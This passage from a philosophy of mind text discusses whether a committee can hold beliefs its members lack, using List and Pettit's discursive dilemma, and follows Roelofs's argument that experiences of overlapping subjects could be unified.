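The committee could vote on *p* and on *q* and accept whatever follows. It would then open on Mondays, although two of its three members think the conditions aren't met. Or it could vote on *p* and then on "*p* and *q*". It would accept the first and reject the second, so it would have to reject *q*, which two members believe. Either way, the group would be consistent, but it would disagree with most of its members on some question. List and Pettit infer that we can't tell what a group believes about a proposition just from what its members believe about that proposition, even though the members' attitudes as a whole determine the group's.

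The gap between a committee and its members is wider with a third condition, *r*. Suppose Dennis accepts only *p* and *q*, Bill only *q* and *r*, and Clara only *p* and *r*. Each condition gets two of the three votes, so a committee that votes on the conditions concludes that all three hold. Every member rejects this conclusion, because each accepts only two of the conditions.

This resembles Reppert's divided inference, with a procedure added to connect the three men. If the committee is a believer, it is the one subject that has all the premises, so the one-subject claim is true of it, but the simplicity claim is false because the committee is made up of three people. A critic may reply that only the person counting the votes infers anything, and that she doesn't need to believe the premises, only to work out what the committee has committed itself to. This is a fair description of a single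 meeting. But if the committee orders stock and hires staff because of the conclusion, and gives it up when Bill changes his vote on *r*, the conclusion depends on the premises much as one person's conclusion does.

The committee still differs from Ana in important ways. It has views about very little, and if believing anything requires many other beliefs, most of those belong to its members rather than to the committee. There is also no reason to think it is conscious, so Smithies would deny that it believes anything. Anyone who extended Putnam's condition on parts from pain to belief would also deny this, because the committee's members are themselves believers. A functionalist has less reason to deny it, though she could say that most actual committees are too disorganised to have beliefs.

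### Sharing an experience

A committee has views that its members lack, but nobody supposes that its members' experiences merge. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, asks whether the experiences of different subjects could be unified, so that they form a whole in the way that Mary's hearing the radio and seeing the protesters do. Bayne and Chalmers asked whether all of one subject's experiences must be unified. The converse, that unified experiences must all have the same subject, seemed too obvious to most philosophers to need an argument. Roelofs considers the following one, with Ana and Ben as the two subjects:

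1. Suppose Ana's experience e₁ and Ben's experience e₂ are unified.
2. When two experiences are unified, there is a third, e₃, that includes them both.
3. Every experience has a subject. So someone has e₃, and therefore has e₁ and e₂ as well.
4. No experience has more than one subject. So whoever has e₃ is Ana, because e₁ is Ana's, and is also Ben, because e₂ is Ben's.
5. Then Ana is Ben, which contradicts the supposition that they are two subjects.

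Roelofs questions step 4, Frege's claim that an idea can have only one bearer. A human being and her brain might share a single pain. Or a patient's left hemisphere might share with her the feelings in her right hand, but not those in her left. In such cases one subject is part of the other, so it isn't very mysterious that they share an experience. Roelofs therefore thinks that subjects can probably be unified only when they overlap, because one is part of the other or because they have a part in common.

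Another objection is that unified experiences change one another. A bitter taste is different when it comes with a sweet smell, so it seems that a subject who had only the taste would have to have it both with the smell and without it. Roelofs thinks this confuses depending on an experience with having it, since how the taste feels may depend on the smell even for a subject who has only the taste. It may also seem impossible to imagine what such unity would be like for a subject who has only one of the experiences. Roelofs compares it to ordinary perception, in which we are aware of some things as present without directly perceiving them. When Ana looks at the front of the shop, for example, she sees it as having a back.

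If Roelofs is right, Kant's divided verse doesn't support the simplicity claim. Words in several minds could belong to one whole thought if those minds were suitably related parts of a larger one. A person's hemispheres might be subjects whose experiences are normally unified, and the surgery might end that unity. But Roelofs's reply doesn't challenge steps 2 and 3, so it still follows that one subject has both experiences. The one-subject claim would be threatened only if someone rejected one of those steps and held that experiences can be unified without any subject having the whole.

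Roelofs's argument is about experiences, but if Ana's and Ben's standing beliefs could combine in the same way, a third believer, with Ana and Ben as parts, would believe both that the shop shuts on Mondays and that today is Monday. As things are, Ana and Ben share no parts, and there is no reason to think they are parts of any larger thinker. On Roelofs's account, their experiences probably couldn't be unified unless surgeons first connected the two of them.
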